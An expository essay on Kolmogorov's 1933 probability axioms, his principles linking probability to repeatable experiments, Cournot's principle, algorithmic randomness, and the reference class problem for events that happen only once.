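# Kolmogorov's axioms of probability and their application to events that cannot be repeated

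## What do Kolmogorov's axioms say, and what do they leave open?

Probability theory, the mathematics of events that may or may not happen, began in the seventeenth century, when Pierre de Fermat and Blaise Pascal exchanged letters about games of chance. It had no standard set of axioms until 1933, when the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published a short book in German, later translated into English as *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950). Most mathematicians and statisticians still start from his axioms.

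Probability theory suits dice and coins well because anyone can throw them again. But people also speak of the probability that a candidate will win the next election, that a defendant is guilty, or that two countries will go to war this year. Such events happen once or not at all, and philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about whether it means anything to give them a probability. The answer depends partly on how much the mathematics assumes, which is rather little.

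Kolmogorov wanted to develop probability "in exactly the same way as Geometry and Algebra". A modern geometer states some relations between points and lines and then proves theorems from those relations alone, whatever points and lines may be in the physical world. Kolmogorov treated events and their probabilities the same way. He could do this because Henri Lebesgue had developed a general theory of measure, which extends the ideas of length and area to very complicated sets, and Maurice Fréchet had then made that theory independent of geometry.

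### The finite axioms

A probability model starts with a *sample space* Ω, the set of all outcomes that the model allows. The modeller fixes Ω before the experiment. For one throw of a die, Ω is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}.

An *event* is a set of outcomes to which the model assigns a probability. "The die shows an even number" is the set {2, 4, 6}, and it occurs if the actual outcome is in that set. The union A ∪ B occurs when at least one of A and B does, and the intersection A ∩ B occurs when both do. The empty set, ∅, contains no outcomes, so it cannot occur. Two events are mutually exclusive if they have no outcome in common.

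The events must form what mathematicians call a field: Ω is an event, and if A and B are events then so are "not A" and "A or B". A *probability measure*, P, assigns a number to every event in the field. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the philosopher Alan Hájek states the conditions on P in their usual modern form:

- Non-negativity: P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
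- Normalisation: P(Ω) = 1. The whole sample space has probability 1.
- Finite additivity: P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B are mutually exclusive.

Kolmogorov counted five axioms at this stage, because he numbered the two requirements on the field separately. The content is the same.

Several other rules follow directly from the axioms. Since A and "not A" are mutually exclusive and together make up Ω, P(not A) = 1 − P(A), and so P(∅) = 0. If every outcome in A is also in B, then P(A) cannot exceed P(B). If A and B overlap, adding their probabilities counts the shared outcomes twice, so P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∩ B).

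When the sample space is finite and every set of outcomes counts as an event, Kolmogorov's method produces every possible probability measure. It assigns each outcome a non-negative number so that the numbers add up to 1, and the probability of an event is the sum of the numbers assigned to its outcomes.

### Two tosses of a coin

Kolmogorov's own illustration is a coin that someone tosses twice. The sample space has four outcomes, {HH, HT, TH, TT}, where HT means heads and then tails. Four outcomes yield sixteen events, counting ∅ and Ω. Three of them are enough to show how the theory works:

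- A, heads on the first toss, is {HH, HT}.
- B, heads on the second toss, is {HH, TH}.
- C, the same face twice, is {HH, TT}.

Suppose the modeller gives each outcome probability 1/4. Then A, B and C each have probability 1/2. The event "at least one head" is A ∪ B, and its probability is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4.

*Conditional probability* is the probability of one event on the supposition that another occurs. The definition is a ratio:

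P(B | A) = P(A ∩ B) / P(A), provided that P(A) > 0.

Here P(B | A) = (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2, so supposing A leaves the probability of B unchanged. In other cases the supposition changes the probability. The probability of two heads is 1/4, but given at least one head it rises to (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3, because TT is ruled out and three equally probable outcomes remain. For a fixed condition, conditional probabilities also satisfy all the axioms. Bayes's theorem, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A, follows in one line from the definition: P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B). It holds for any probability measure, and accepting it does not commit anyone to a view of what probabilities are.

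Two events are *independent* if P(A ∩ B) = P(A) P(B). When P(A) is above zero, this is equivalent to P(B | A) = P(B), which means that supposing A makes no difference to the probability of B. The two tosses are independent, since 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2. Three or more events can be independent in pairs without being independent as a group. In the model above, A and C are independent, and so are B and C. But all three occur together exactly when the outcome is HH, which has probability 1/4, and full independence would require 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Kolmogorov credited an example of this form to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein.

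The axioms do not require the modeller to assign probability 1/4 to each of the four outcomes. Each row below is a probability measure on the same sample space and satisfies every axiom.

| Model | HH | HT | TH | TT | P(B) | P(B given A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, independent tosses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Biased coin, independent tosses | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
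| Second toss tends to repeat the first | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Heads certain both times | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The models in the first and third rows both give heads probability 1/2 on each toss, but they differ in how the tosses are related. So the probabilities of single tosses do not determine whether the tosses are independent. Independence is a further assumption, and Kolmogorov thought it was hard to justify. He called the question of when we may regard real events as independent one of the most important problems in the philosophy of the natural sciences, and he put it outside the scope of his book.

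Kolmogorov returned to independence in a 1956 chapter for general readers, reprinted as *The Theory of Probability* (2004). He took the probability that a newborn child is a boy to be 22/43, or about 0.512, and considered births on days when Jupiter and Mars are in conjunction. If planets do not influence births, the conditional probability of a boy on those days is also 22/43. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone had ever counted such births, and he did not expect a count to show anything different. He argued that the product rule is a purely formal condition, and that theorems about it would interest few people if it had no connection with the absence of causal influence.

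### Infinitely many events

Some models need infinitely many outcomes. If someone tosses a fair coin until heads first appears, the first head may come on toss 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Finite additivity covers the sum of any finite number of these terms. Kolmogorov added a sixth axiom, continuity, to cover the whole infinite list, which adds up to 1. The axiom requires P(Aₙ) to approach 0 as n grows for any sequence of events A₁, A₂, A₃, … in which each event contains the next and no outcome belongs to all of them. In the coin example, if Aₙ is "the first head comes after toss n", its probability is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 0.

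Given the other axioms, continuity is equivalent to *countable additivity*. If A₁, A₂, A₃, … are mutually exclusive events and their union is also an event, then

P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃ ∪ …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

The rule applies only to events that can be listed one by one. The points on a line cannot be listed this way, so a model can give every single point probability 0 and the whole line probability 1. An event of probability 0 is therefore not always impossible.

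The sixth axiom follows from the other five in finite models but is an additional restriction in infinite ones. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, describes a measure on infinite series of trials that satisfies the first five axioms but violates the sixth. Under this measure, an event has probability 0 of occurring on any given trial but probability 1 of occurring on some trial. For every n, the probability that it occurs, but not in the first n trials, is therefore 1. No series meets this condition for every n, so continuity fails. Nobody can write out such a measure explicitly, because the proof that it exists relies on the axiom of choice or something similar.

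Kolmogorov argued that any process people can observe yields only finitely many distinguishable events, so infinite models are idealisations. He found it "almost impossible to elucidate" what the axiom of continuity means in experience, and he adopted it "arbitrarily" because it had proved useful in many kinds of research. Some later writers have preferred to do without it.

### The law of large numbers

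The axioms do not mention relative frequency, the number of times an event occurs divided by the number of trials. The law of large numbers is a theorem that connects the two. Consider n independent trials, in each of which an event has the same probability p, and let m be the number of trials in which it occurs. For any margin ε greater than 0,

P(|m/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ p(1 − p) / (nε²).

In the proof, each trial scores 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The expected value of a score, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities, is p. Its variance, the expected squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add, so the total m has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n divides the variance by n², so the relative frequency has variance p(1 − p)/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that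 a quantity lies ε or more from its expected value is at most its variance divided by ε². If that probability were larger, the distant values alone would contribute more than the whole variance.

For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and a margin of 0.02, the bound is (0.5 × 0.5) / (10,000 × 0.0004) = 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. The chance that the share of heads falls outside the range from 48 to 52 per cent is therefore at most 6.25 per cent. This bound is very loose. In his 1956 chapter, Kolmogorov used a sharper approximation for the same numbers and put the probability of staying within the margin above 0.9999, so the chance of a larger deviation is below 0.01 per cent. The simple bound still proves the law, because for any fixed margin it shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

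The theorem bounds only the probability that a frequency strays from the underlying probability, so it does not prove that frequencies must settle at probabilities. A run of 10,000 heads has probability 1/2 to the power of 10,000, which is tiny but above zero. Kolmogorov considered explaining the figure of 0.9999 by repeating the whole series of 10,000 tosses many times and counting how many series stay within the margin. That proportion will probably be close to 0.9999, but this second "probably" needs the same explanation. He concluded that however many times the step is repeated, the last one still relies on an imprecise, everyday notion of probability.

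The theorem also depends on its two assumptions. If a machine tosses a fair coin once and then prints the result 10,000 times, every printed line has probability 1/2 of being heads, yet the relative frequency of heads must be 0 or 1. Here p is the same for every line, but the lines are not independent. If p changes from trial to trial, there is no single value for the frequency to approach. Mathematicians have weakened the independence condition in various ways, but some condition has to remain. The axioms do not supply such assumptions about real trials, and Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one has to postulate them.

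### One formal theory, many readings

The axioms give probability 1 to Ω and 0 to ∅ but leave the other starting probabilities to the modeller. For an election with two candidates and a sample space of two outcomes, they allow 0.7 and 0.3, as well as 0.01 and 0.99, or even 1 for the eventual winner and 0 for the loser. They exclude 0.7 and 0.4, because these add up to more than 1. The same assignments are allowed and excluded whether or not the election could be repeated.

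P does not have to concern uncertainty either. Let Ω be the surface of a square table with an area of one square metre, and let P be the area of a region of it. Areas are never negative, the whole table has area 1, and the areas of regions that do not overlap add up. The left half and the far half are independent, since each has area 1/2 and their overlap has area 1/4, the product of the two. Mass, length and volume also satisfy the axioms once they are divided by the total. Kolmogorov welcomed this, writing that an axiomatic theory has an "unlimited number of concrete interpretations", some of them in fields that have nothing to do with random events.

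The axioms do not specify what P stands for. Areas on a table, measured as fractions of the whole, satisfy them, but a forecaster who states a probability does not mean an area. Philosophers call an account of what P stands for an interpretation of probability, and three kinds matter most for events that happen once. On a frequency interpretation, the probability of an event is the relative frequency with which it occurs in a series of trials, real or hypothetical. On a propensity interpretation, it is the strength of a set-up's physical tendency to produce the event. On a belief interpretation, it is a credence, a person's degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1.

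Anyone who proposes an interpretation of probability has to show that the quantity it uses obeys the axioms. For relative frequencies in a finite series, counting is enough. Credences can violate the axioms, as when a person is 60 per cent sure that a candidate will win and 60 per cent sure that the same candidate will not. Anyone who equates probability with credence therefore needs an argument that holding both credences is a mistake. Kolmogorov tied probability to conditions that can be repeated any number of times, in a two-page section that he told purely mathematical readers they could skip.

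## What did Kolmogorov require of the world before his theory applies?

The two-page section stands between the fifth axiom and the sixth. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, translate all of it, under the title "The relation to the world of experience". (The German title of Kolmogorov's book begins with the word *Grundbegriffe*, "basic concepts".) Kolmogorov's procedure for applying probability theory has four steps:

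1. Start with a *complex of conditions*, S, that allows unlimited repetition.
2. Choose which results of S to study, and list every outcome that seems possible beforehand. This list is the sample space. Some of the outcomes on it may never occur.
3. Choose an event A, which is a set of these outcomes.
4. "Under certain conditions", which Kolmogorov declined to go into, assume that A has a number P(A) that satisfies two principles, which he labelled A and B.

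In Kolmogorov's example of two coin tosses, S consists of both tosses. One trial therefore yields a pair such as HT, and repeating S means tossing the coin twice more. The choice of S determines what counts as one trial.

In his 1956 chapter, Kolmogorov wrote the probability of an event A under conditions S as P(A/S) and illustrated it with electric lamps. S is the manufacture of one type of lamp in one factory, with given materials and methods, and A is the event that a lamp burns for at least 2,000 hours. Suppose that practically every lamp fails between 500 and 10,000 hours. A buyer learns little from those limits and much more from knowing that about 80 per cent of the lamps last at least 2,000 hours. But that figure describes the factory's production only if a second sample of lamps gives roughly the same result as the first.

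Kolmogorov did not explain what the "certain conditions" in step 4 are. Shafer and Vovk conjecture that he was thinking of three sources of probabilities that the applied mathematician Richard von Mises had named: gambling devices, statistical phenomena and physical theory.

In the 1956 chapter, Kolmogorov filled part of the gap by requiring that nobody have a method for picking out, in advance, trials in which A is unusually frequent. A well-run state lottery meets this requirement, since people who prefer even-numbered tickets do no better than people who prefer odd ones. Artillery fire is less simple. About half of all shells land within a certain distance of the average point of impact, and the share is the same if one counts only every second shot. But if the gunners pick out shells of nearly identical weight, the shots may scatter much less.

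Kolmogorov concluded that S must include the permitted ways of forming a series of trials. Given such an S, he regarded the probability of A as an objective feature of the connection between S and A. An observer who could predict the flight of every shell would not change this probability, as long as the gunners fired in the usual way and ignored the observer's advice.

### Principles A and B

The two principles connect the number P(A) with what people observe:

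- **Principle A.** Let m be the number of times that A occurs in n repetitions of S. When n is large, the relative frequency m/n is practically certain to lie close to P(A).
- **Principle B.** When P(A) is very small, A is practically certain not to happen on a single given trial.

Kolmogorov did not specify how large n must be, how close the frequency must be to P(A), or how small P(A) must be. In the 1956 chapter he wrote that the probabilities people may neglect depend on the practical situation. Planners of artillery fire neglected probabilities of up to 0.05, because a stricter standard would have used too many shells. Astronomers neglected only probabilities of 0.001 or 0.003.

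He also described a test of a new medicine. The usual medicine helps half of the patients who take it. Doctors give the new one to ten patients and agree beforehand to call it better if at least eight improve. If the two medicines are equally good, all 1,024 patterns of success and failure are equally probable, and 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of them contain eight or more successes. The doctors then wrongly prefer the new medicine with probability 56/1,024, or about 0.05. If at least eight patients improve, the doctors treat the whole test on ten patients as one trial and reason by Principle B that an event this improbable should not have happened, so they reject the assumption that the medicines are equally good. Kolmogorov considered 0.05 too lax for serious scientific work.

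Kolmogorov warned that two practically certain claims are slightly less certain together, and that with a very large number of claims, the practical certainty of each implies nothing about whether all of them are true. For example, if each of 10,000 independent series of trials has probability 0.9999 of producing a frequency within some margin, the probability that all of them do is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37.

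For the same reason, anyone who uses Principle B has to choose the event before the trial. In a lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has one chance in a million of winning. Principle B supports the expectation that a ticket named before the draw will lose, but not the conclusion that every ticket will lose. Philosophers call this puzzle the lottery paradox.

### From frequencies to axioms

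Kolmogorov used Principle A to motivate his first five axioms. Suppose someone throws a die 600 times and gets 97 ones and 104 twos. No throw is both a one and a two, so "one or two" occurred 201 times, and 201/600 = 97/600 + 104/600. Relative frequencies of mutually exclusive events always add up in this way. Kolmogorov reasoned that if probabilities lie close to frequencies, it "appears appropriate" to give them the same rule. A relative frequency is also never negative, and the frequency of the whole sample space is always 1.

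In 1956 he defended the definition of conditional probability the same way. If A occurs in m of n trials, and B occurs together with A in k of them, then B occurs in k/m of the trials in which A occurs. This fraction equals k/n divided by m/n, just as P(B | A) equals P(A ∩ B) divided by P(A).

The argument motivates the axioms but does not prove them. Frequencies obey the addition rule exactly but match probabilities only roughly, so Kolmogorov chose exact rules for numbers that nobody can measure exactly. He also had to assume that the events with probabilities form a field, which he thought was usually safe.

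The argument does not lead to the sixth axiom, continuity, or to the equivalent rule of countable additivity. Any real series of trials is finite, so a count of frequencies never involves an infinite sum. Kolmogorov therefore thought that countable additivity has hardly any empirical meaning. Shafer and Vovk find the same attitude in the French mathematician Émile Borel, who made the rule central to probability theory in 1909. Borel kept it because he had met no case in which giving it up seemed useful. Fréchet had debated the rule with the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, but Kolmogorov offered no substantive argument for it.

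### The debt to von Mises

In a footnote, Kolmogorov acknowledged that he had largely followed von Mises in stating what the theory needs from the world. Von Mises had defined probability through collectives, which are idealised infinite series of trials with stable frequencies and no exploitable pattern. Shafer and Vovk interpret Principle A as a finite version of the demand for stable frequencies, and they connect Principle B with the demand for no exploitable pattern. If nobody can pick out an unusual part of the series, nobody can pick out an unusual single trial. Whoever picks a trial should therefore expect the usual result, which is that A does not occur when P(A) is very small.

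Kolmogorov nevertheless left collectives out of his theory. He explained why in a 1939 letter to Fréchet, translated in Shafer and Vovk's *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2003). Real series of trials are finite, though they may be very long. Only a theory of such series would reflect experience truthfully, but it would need notions like "approximate" stability, which he thought mathematics could not define. Infinite collectives are mathematically exact but idealised, and they relate to experience no more directly than any other axiomatic theory does. Kolmogorov found it simplest to go straight from the rough finite theory to the axioms.

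### Cournot's principle

Principle B is much older than von Mises's work. It is now named after Antoine-Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century French mathematician and economist, but the idea goes back to Jacob Bernoulli. In his 1713 book, which contained the first law of large numbers, Bernoulli proposed treating a very high probability as "moral certainty". The naturalist Buffon suggested in 1777 that a probability of 9,999/10,000 was enough.

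Cournot compared very improbable events to a heavy cone balancing on its tip, which is mathematically possible but physically impossible. According to Shafer and Vovk, he seems to have been the first to claim, in 1843, that probability theory gains empirical meaning only when we treat events of vanishingly small probability as impossible. Borel later set the threshold for such events at one in a million on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. Paul Lévy, with whom Kolmogorov discussed probability at length during a visit to France, regarded Cournot's principle as the only connection between the mathematics and reality.

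Many German-speaking authors rejected Cournot's principle. The philosopher Johannes von Kries accepted Bernoulli's theorem but thought it proved only that a large deviation of frequency from probability is as unlikely as, say, some long run of successes. He considered what will actually happen a separate question. Emanuel Czuber, author of an influential textbook, objected that an event can happen however small its probability. Shafer and Vovk suggest that the dispute may be about words, since both sides act as if a very improbable event will not happen. Cournot, however, wanted a definite prediction, because a theory that rules nothing out has no connection to experience.

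Other authors preferred the weaker principle that a very improbable event happens only rarely in repeated trials. Together with the law of large numbers, this implies that frequencies are *usually* close to probabilities. But a statistician who estimates a probability from one series of 10,000 trials also assumes that the frequency in that series is close to the probability. This assumption requires a principle about a particular case, such as Principle B.

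Fréchet proposed the name "Cournot's principle" in 1949. De Finetti, who identified probability with a person's degree of belief, ridiculed the principle. He did not object to the advice to act as if a very improbable event will not happen, but he thought this advice merely followed from what "probability" means and so could not link the theory to the world. Discussion of the principle faded after the 1950s.

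### A single trial and a non-repeatable event

Principle B concerns one trial, but it does not cover every event that happens once, because the trial must be a realisation of S, and S must allow unlimited repetition. The same number P(A) must also satisfy Principle A, which does not apply where no further trials are possible.

A particular lamp burns out only once, but whether it lasts 2,000 hours is the result of a *single trial*, one run of conditions that can be repeated, because the factory can make more lamps in the same way. The result of an election between two named candidates is a *non-repeatable event* if the relevant conditions are those particular voters, candidates and circumstances, which will not come together again. Kolmogorov's procedure can give the lamp's survival a probability, but it fails at step 1 for the election. He gave no way to apply his theory to such an event,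 though he did not argue that it cannot have a probability in some other sense.

Even when conditions are repeatable, a probability may not apply to a particular trial. Kolmogorov held that a figure such as 0.9999, which describes nearly all series of 10,000 trials, applies to a particular series only if there is some reason to think that this series has no special features. Likewise, a buyer who knows that someone dropped the lamp should not rely on the factory's 80 per cent.

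Shafer and Vovk think Kolmogorov's philosophy never became as popular as his axioms partly because it required repetition. Probabilists went on to study stochastic processes, which model systems that change at random over time, and to assign probabilities to whole histories of a system. A physicist may be able to repeat one step of a system's history by returning the system to the same state many times. But many applications have only one complete history. For example, nobody can rerun a century of share prices.

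### Why two principles?

Principle A looks redundant because it seems to follow from Principle B. A series of n trials can be treated as one large trial. By the law of large numbers, the probability that the frequency m/n differs from P(A) by more than ε is at most 1/(4nε²), whatever P(A) is. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.0025 for a million trials and 0.000025 for a hundred million. By Principle B, an event this improbable will not happen, so the frequency will be close to P(A). Borel and Lévy often made this argument.

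Vovk, in his note of August 2026, asks why Kolmogorov still stated both principles. The derivation of Principle A from Principle B treats n trials as a single trial and applies Principle B to it, whereas Kolmogorov's S describes only one of the n. Vovk calls trials B-combinable if Principle B applies to the whole series, and A-combinable if Principle A does, which would mean repeating the whole series many times. The derivation requires trials that are B-combinable, and it also assumes that they are independent and that the event A has the same probability in each.

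Perhaps Kolmogorov did not think trials could be combined. Vovk finds this unattractive, because it would severely limit what the theory can cover. Or perhaps Kolmogorov thought they could be combined but doubted that they were independent. Lamps from one batch may share a filament defect. Shafer and Vovk had also noted earlier that a model may be accurate enough for one trial but not for a long series. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is 0.501 but the model puts it at 0.5. The error is negligible for one toss. But over a hundred million tosses, the model makes it practically certain that the share of heads will lie within 0.0003 of 0.5, and that prediction will fail.

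Vovk prefers another explanation. Principle A gives a way, in principle, to measure a probability, and it also motivates the axioms. The law of large numbers cannot motivate the axioms, because it is a theorem derived from them. In a letter of October 1932, Kolmogorov called the section "Empirische Begründung der Axiome" (the empirical justification of the axioms), which supports Vovk's reading. That heading does not rule out worries about independence, which Kolmogorov defined only later in the book.

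Reznikov (2018), in *Bernoulli's Theorem and Kolmogorov's Requirement on the Closeness of Probability and Frequencies* (in Russian), also rejects the charge that Principle A is redundant. He argues that, on a consistent frequency interpretation, the principle holds because frequencies are stable, not because it follows from Bernoulli's theorem. If he is right, no theorem can replace the assumption that repeated trials behave regularly.

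### Events of probability zero

Kolmogorov's last remark in the section concerns events with P(A) = 0. By Principle B, such an event is practically impossible on a particular trial, but he added that it may still occur in a long enough series of trials. Principle A requires only that m/n be very small, and it might equal 1/n, which means that the event happened once.

Vovk points out that this contradicts modern intuition. Over a number of trials fixed in advance, the probability that A occurs at least once cannot exceed the sum of its probabilities on the separate trials, which is 0 + 0 + … + 0 = 0. This follows from the first five axioms, even if the trials are not independent. With countable additivity, the same reasoning extends to an infinite series of trials, so A has probability 0 of ever occurring.

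The remark can still be true if nobody fixes the number of trials in advance, and S does allow unlimited repetition. Vovk's measure that violates continuity is meant for this case. Under it, A has probability 0 on each trial but probability 1 of occurring at some point. This is like choosing at random from all the whole numbers, each with probability 0, and having A occur only on the trial with the chosen number.

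Vovk proves that such a measure gives the same probability as an ordinary model in which A never occurs, for every event that depends on a fixed finite number of trials. The trials are also independent under this measure. An observer who stops at the first occurrence of A finds a frequency of exactly 1/n, as in Kolmogorov's remark. The remark is therefore consistent with the five axioms that precede it in the book, but not with the axiom of continuity, which Kolmogorov introduced in the next chapter. This consistency is not evidence that Kolmogorov had such a measure in mind. He and his former student Albert Shiryaev toned the remark down and dropped the example of 1/n in the second Russian edition of 1974.

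### Randomness without probability

Kolmogorov wrote only briefly about the philosophy of probability in the decades after 1933. Shafer and Vovk note that a longer treatment would have been very dangerous in the Soviet Union. In the 1960s he returned to the foundations through mathematics.

Vovk and Shafer (2003), in *Kolmogorov's contributions to the foundations of probability*, report that Kolmogorov had long held two opinions. He thought that we can learn nothing about real applications, where the number of trials is finite, from limits of frequencies in infinite series. He also thought that nobody can develop a frequency theory of finite series by purely mathematical means. He never gave up the first opinion, but he abandoned the second in *On Tables of Random Numbers* (Kolmogorov, 1963), which he wrote in India in 1962. The paper defines randomness for a finite table of zeros and ones.

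The definition uses a set of admissible rules for selecting entries from the table. A rule may not use the value of an entry to decide whether to select it. The table is random, to within a margin ε, if every sufficiently large selection contains nearly the same share of ones. The table 010101… fails, because the rule "take every second entry" selects identical entries. The set of rules must not be too large, since for almost any table some elaborate rule happens to select only ones. Kolmogorov relied on there being few simple rules.

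By 1965 he was working with a more direct idea, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence. This is the length in bits of the sequence's shortest description, under a universal method whose descriptions are almost as short as those of any other method. Consider the sequences of 100 zeros and ones that contain exactly 50 ones. There are about 10²⁹ of them, so about 96 bits are enough to identify any one of them. The alternating sequence has a much shorter description. Most of the others do not, because there are far fewer short descriptions than sequences. Fewer than one in 500,000 of these sequences has a description shorter than 76 bits. Kolmogorov called a sequence *Bernoulli* if its complexity, given its length and its number of ones, is close to the maximum. He proposed complexity as a new foundation for probability in *On the Logical Foundations of Information Theory and Probability Theory*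 (1969).

To apply this theory, one assumes that the actual outcome will not be among the few with very short descriptions. Vovk and Shafer compare this assumption to Principle B and note that Principle A is no longer essential. The assumption also clarifies why the event in Principle B has to be chosen beforehand. People can single out an outcome in advance only if they can describe it, and the assumption excludes outcomes that are easy to describe, whether or not anyone has named them.

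The theory helps with some events that happen only once, because it applies to a single finite sequence that nobody has to repeat. Kolmogorov also defined models for sequences in which each entry depends on the one before, so the theory can handle some histories that occur only once. But the sequence has to be long. If the only question is which of two candidates will win, one bit describes either outcome and neither is much simpler than the other, so the assumption excludes neither.

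According to Vovk, Kolmogorov's preface to the 1974 edition pointed out a fundamental limitation of the two-page section and directed readers to his papers on complexity. At a symposium in 1982 he went further and questioned whether everything random has a probability. Shiryaev quotes the English text in *On the Evolution of the von Mises' Notion of Randomness*. Kolmogorov observed that in everyday language people call a phenomenon random when they cannot find a regularity that would let them predict its results precisely. He saw "no ground to believe that a random phenomenon should possess any definitive probability". He therefore distinguished "proper randomness", the absence of any regularity, from "stochastic randomness", the subject of probability theory.

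A Russian version appeared in 1986. *On regularities of mass random phenomena* (Ivanenko and Labkovsky, 2012) translates its term for the wider notion as randomness in the "broad sense". Nobody can predict an election precisely, so it can be random in this sense without being stochastically random. In Kolmogorov's view, unpredictability alone does not justify assigning a probability.

Ivanenko and Labkovsky asked what regularity remains when a phenomenon is random only in the broad sense. For example, in a series of alternating blocks of ones and zeros, each twice as long as the one before, the relative frequency of ones keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. They prove that the regularity of every mass phenomenon of this sort is a set of probability measures. In the example, the set includes every probability of a one from 1/3 to 2/3. For a stochastic phenomenon, it contains only one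 measure. Their theorem still concerns phenomena that occur many times, and a single election has no long-run frequencies, whether stable or varying.

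## When do two situations count as repetitions of the same experiment?

No two situations are alike in every respect. Two lamps from Kolmogorov's factory have slightly different filaments and were made at different moments. They count as repetitions of one experiment because the complex of conditions, S, includes only the type of lamp, the materials and the methods. A change of description can also turn a non-repeatable event into one trial of a repeatable experiment. An election between two named candidates happens once, but if one of them is the sitting president, it is also one of many national elections in which a sitting president has stood again. To call an event repeatable, someone must first decide which differences to ignore, and people may decide differently.

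### The reference class problem

Frequencies usually depend on which situations count as repetitions. In 1866 the English logician John Venn pointed out that every individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. A familiar example, which goes back to Venn, is the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), will live to sixty-one. Consumptives have a lower survival rate than Englishmen aged fifty, and Smith belongs to both groups. A reference class is the group whose frequency someone uses as the probability for one case. The *reference class problem* is that different classes give the same case different probabilities, often with no clear reason to prefer one.

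The choice of which situations count as repetitions can affect a prison sentence. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes the case of Charles Shonubi. Officers arrested him at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. He had possibly made eight smuggling trips, and the sentencing guidelines required the court to estimate the total amount of heroin he had carried. A government statistician used data on Nigerian drug smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips. But Shonubi also lived in New Jersey and worked as a toll collector, and smugglers caught at other airports might have carried different amounts.

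Critics have often treated the reference class problem as a fatal objection to the frequency interpretation, but Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of every major interpretation face it. The classical interpretation divides probability equally among the possible cases, so the result depends on how one lists them. For two tosses of a coin, exactly one head has probability 1/3 if the cases are no heads, one head and two heads, but 1/2 if they are HH, HT, TH and TT. The logical interpretation treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, so it depends on which evidence one chooses. A propensity belongs to a set-up, so it depends on how one specifies the set-up.

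People who equate probability with credence can avoid choosing a reference class by allowing any credences that satisfy the axioms. Hájek replied that such an account leaves it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. If the account adds that credences should match known frequencies, one must again choose which frequency to use. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise argues that switching from propensities to credences does not help, because the difficulty lies in finding the objective considerations that should constrain a credence. Von Mises denied that one person's death has a probability at all.

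Hájek separated a metaphysical problem from an epistemic one. The metaphysical problem is what John Smith's probability of survival is. Hájek answered that the question is incomplete, like asking how far away a town is without saying from where. Smith has one probability of survival given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he is consumptive, and the two do not conflict. Hájek therefore wanted to treat conditional probability as basic, whereas Kolmogorov had defined it as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. The epistemic problem is which conditional probability Smith or his insurer should rely on, and Hájek conceded that his proposal does not solve it.

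### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who defended a frequency interpretation, advised handling the epistemic problem by using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. An invented example shows how far this advice helps. A hospital's records show that a complication followed a certain operation in 200 of 1,000 patients over eighty and in 50 of 500 patients who ran regularly. Eight patients were runners over eighty, and three of them had the complication. The next patient, Ruth, is eighty-three and runs.

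The two large classes have rates of 20 and 10 per cent, and the narrowest class has a rate of 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. It can be higher than both because the two larger classes' rates are compatible with anything from none to all of the eight having the complication. A rate from eight people is also very unstable, since one case more or fewer would have made it 50 or 25 per cent. If the underlying rate for such patients were only 20 per cent, three or more of eight would still have the complication about one time in five. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the underlying rate at least 95 per cent of the time, runs from about 9 to 76 per cent.

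The narrowest class does not have reliable statistics, so under Reichenbach's advice Ruth's surgeon must go back to the larger classes. The advice does not settle which of the two to use. Both rates are reliable to within about three percentage points, and neither class is narrower in the relevant sense, because neither contains the other. The surgeon could take the midpoint, 15 per cent, but nothing in the records supports that figure for runners over eighty. Reichenbach foresaw such cases and accepted that the rates in two classes do not determine the rate in their overlap. He could only recommend collecting more cases there.

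More cases would help. If 30 of 80 elderly runners had suffered the complication, the rate would still be 37.5 per cent, but the interval would shrink to roughly 27 to 49 per cent, and most surgeons would prefer this rate to the other two. They could then narrow the group to elderly runners with high blood pressure, but they would again have too few cases. How far they can narrow the group depends on how many records the hospital has kept, which has nothing to do with Ruth.

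*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) takes an example from earlier philosophers in which the narrowest class has no usable records. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99 per cent based on the whole crowd, 10 per cent based on the Boy Scouts and 33 per cent based on the Canadians. These particular numbers imply that Alfred paid, because nine scouts and two Canadians can be among ten payers only if at least one person was both, and only Alfred was. With twenty payers, that would not follow.

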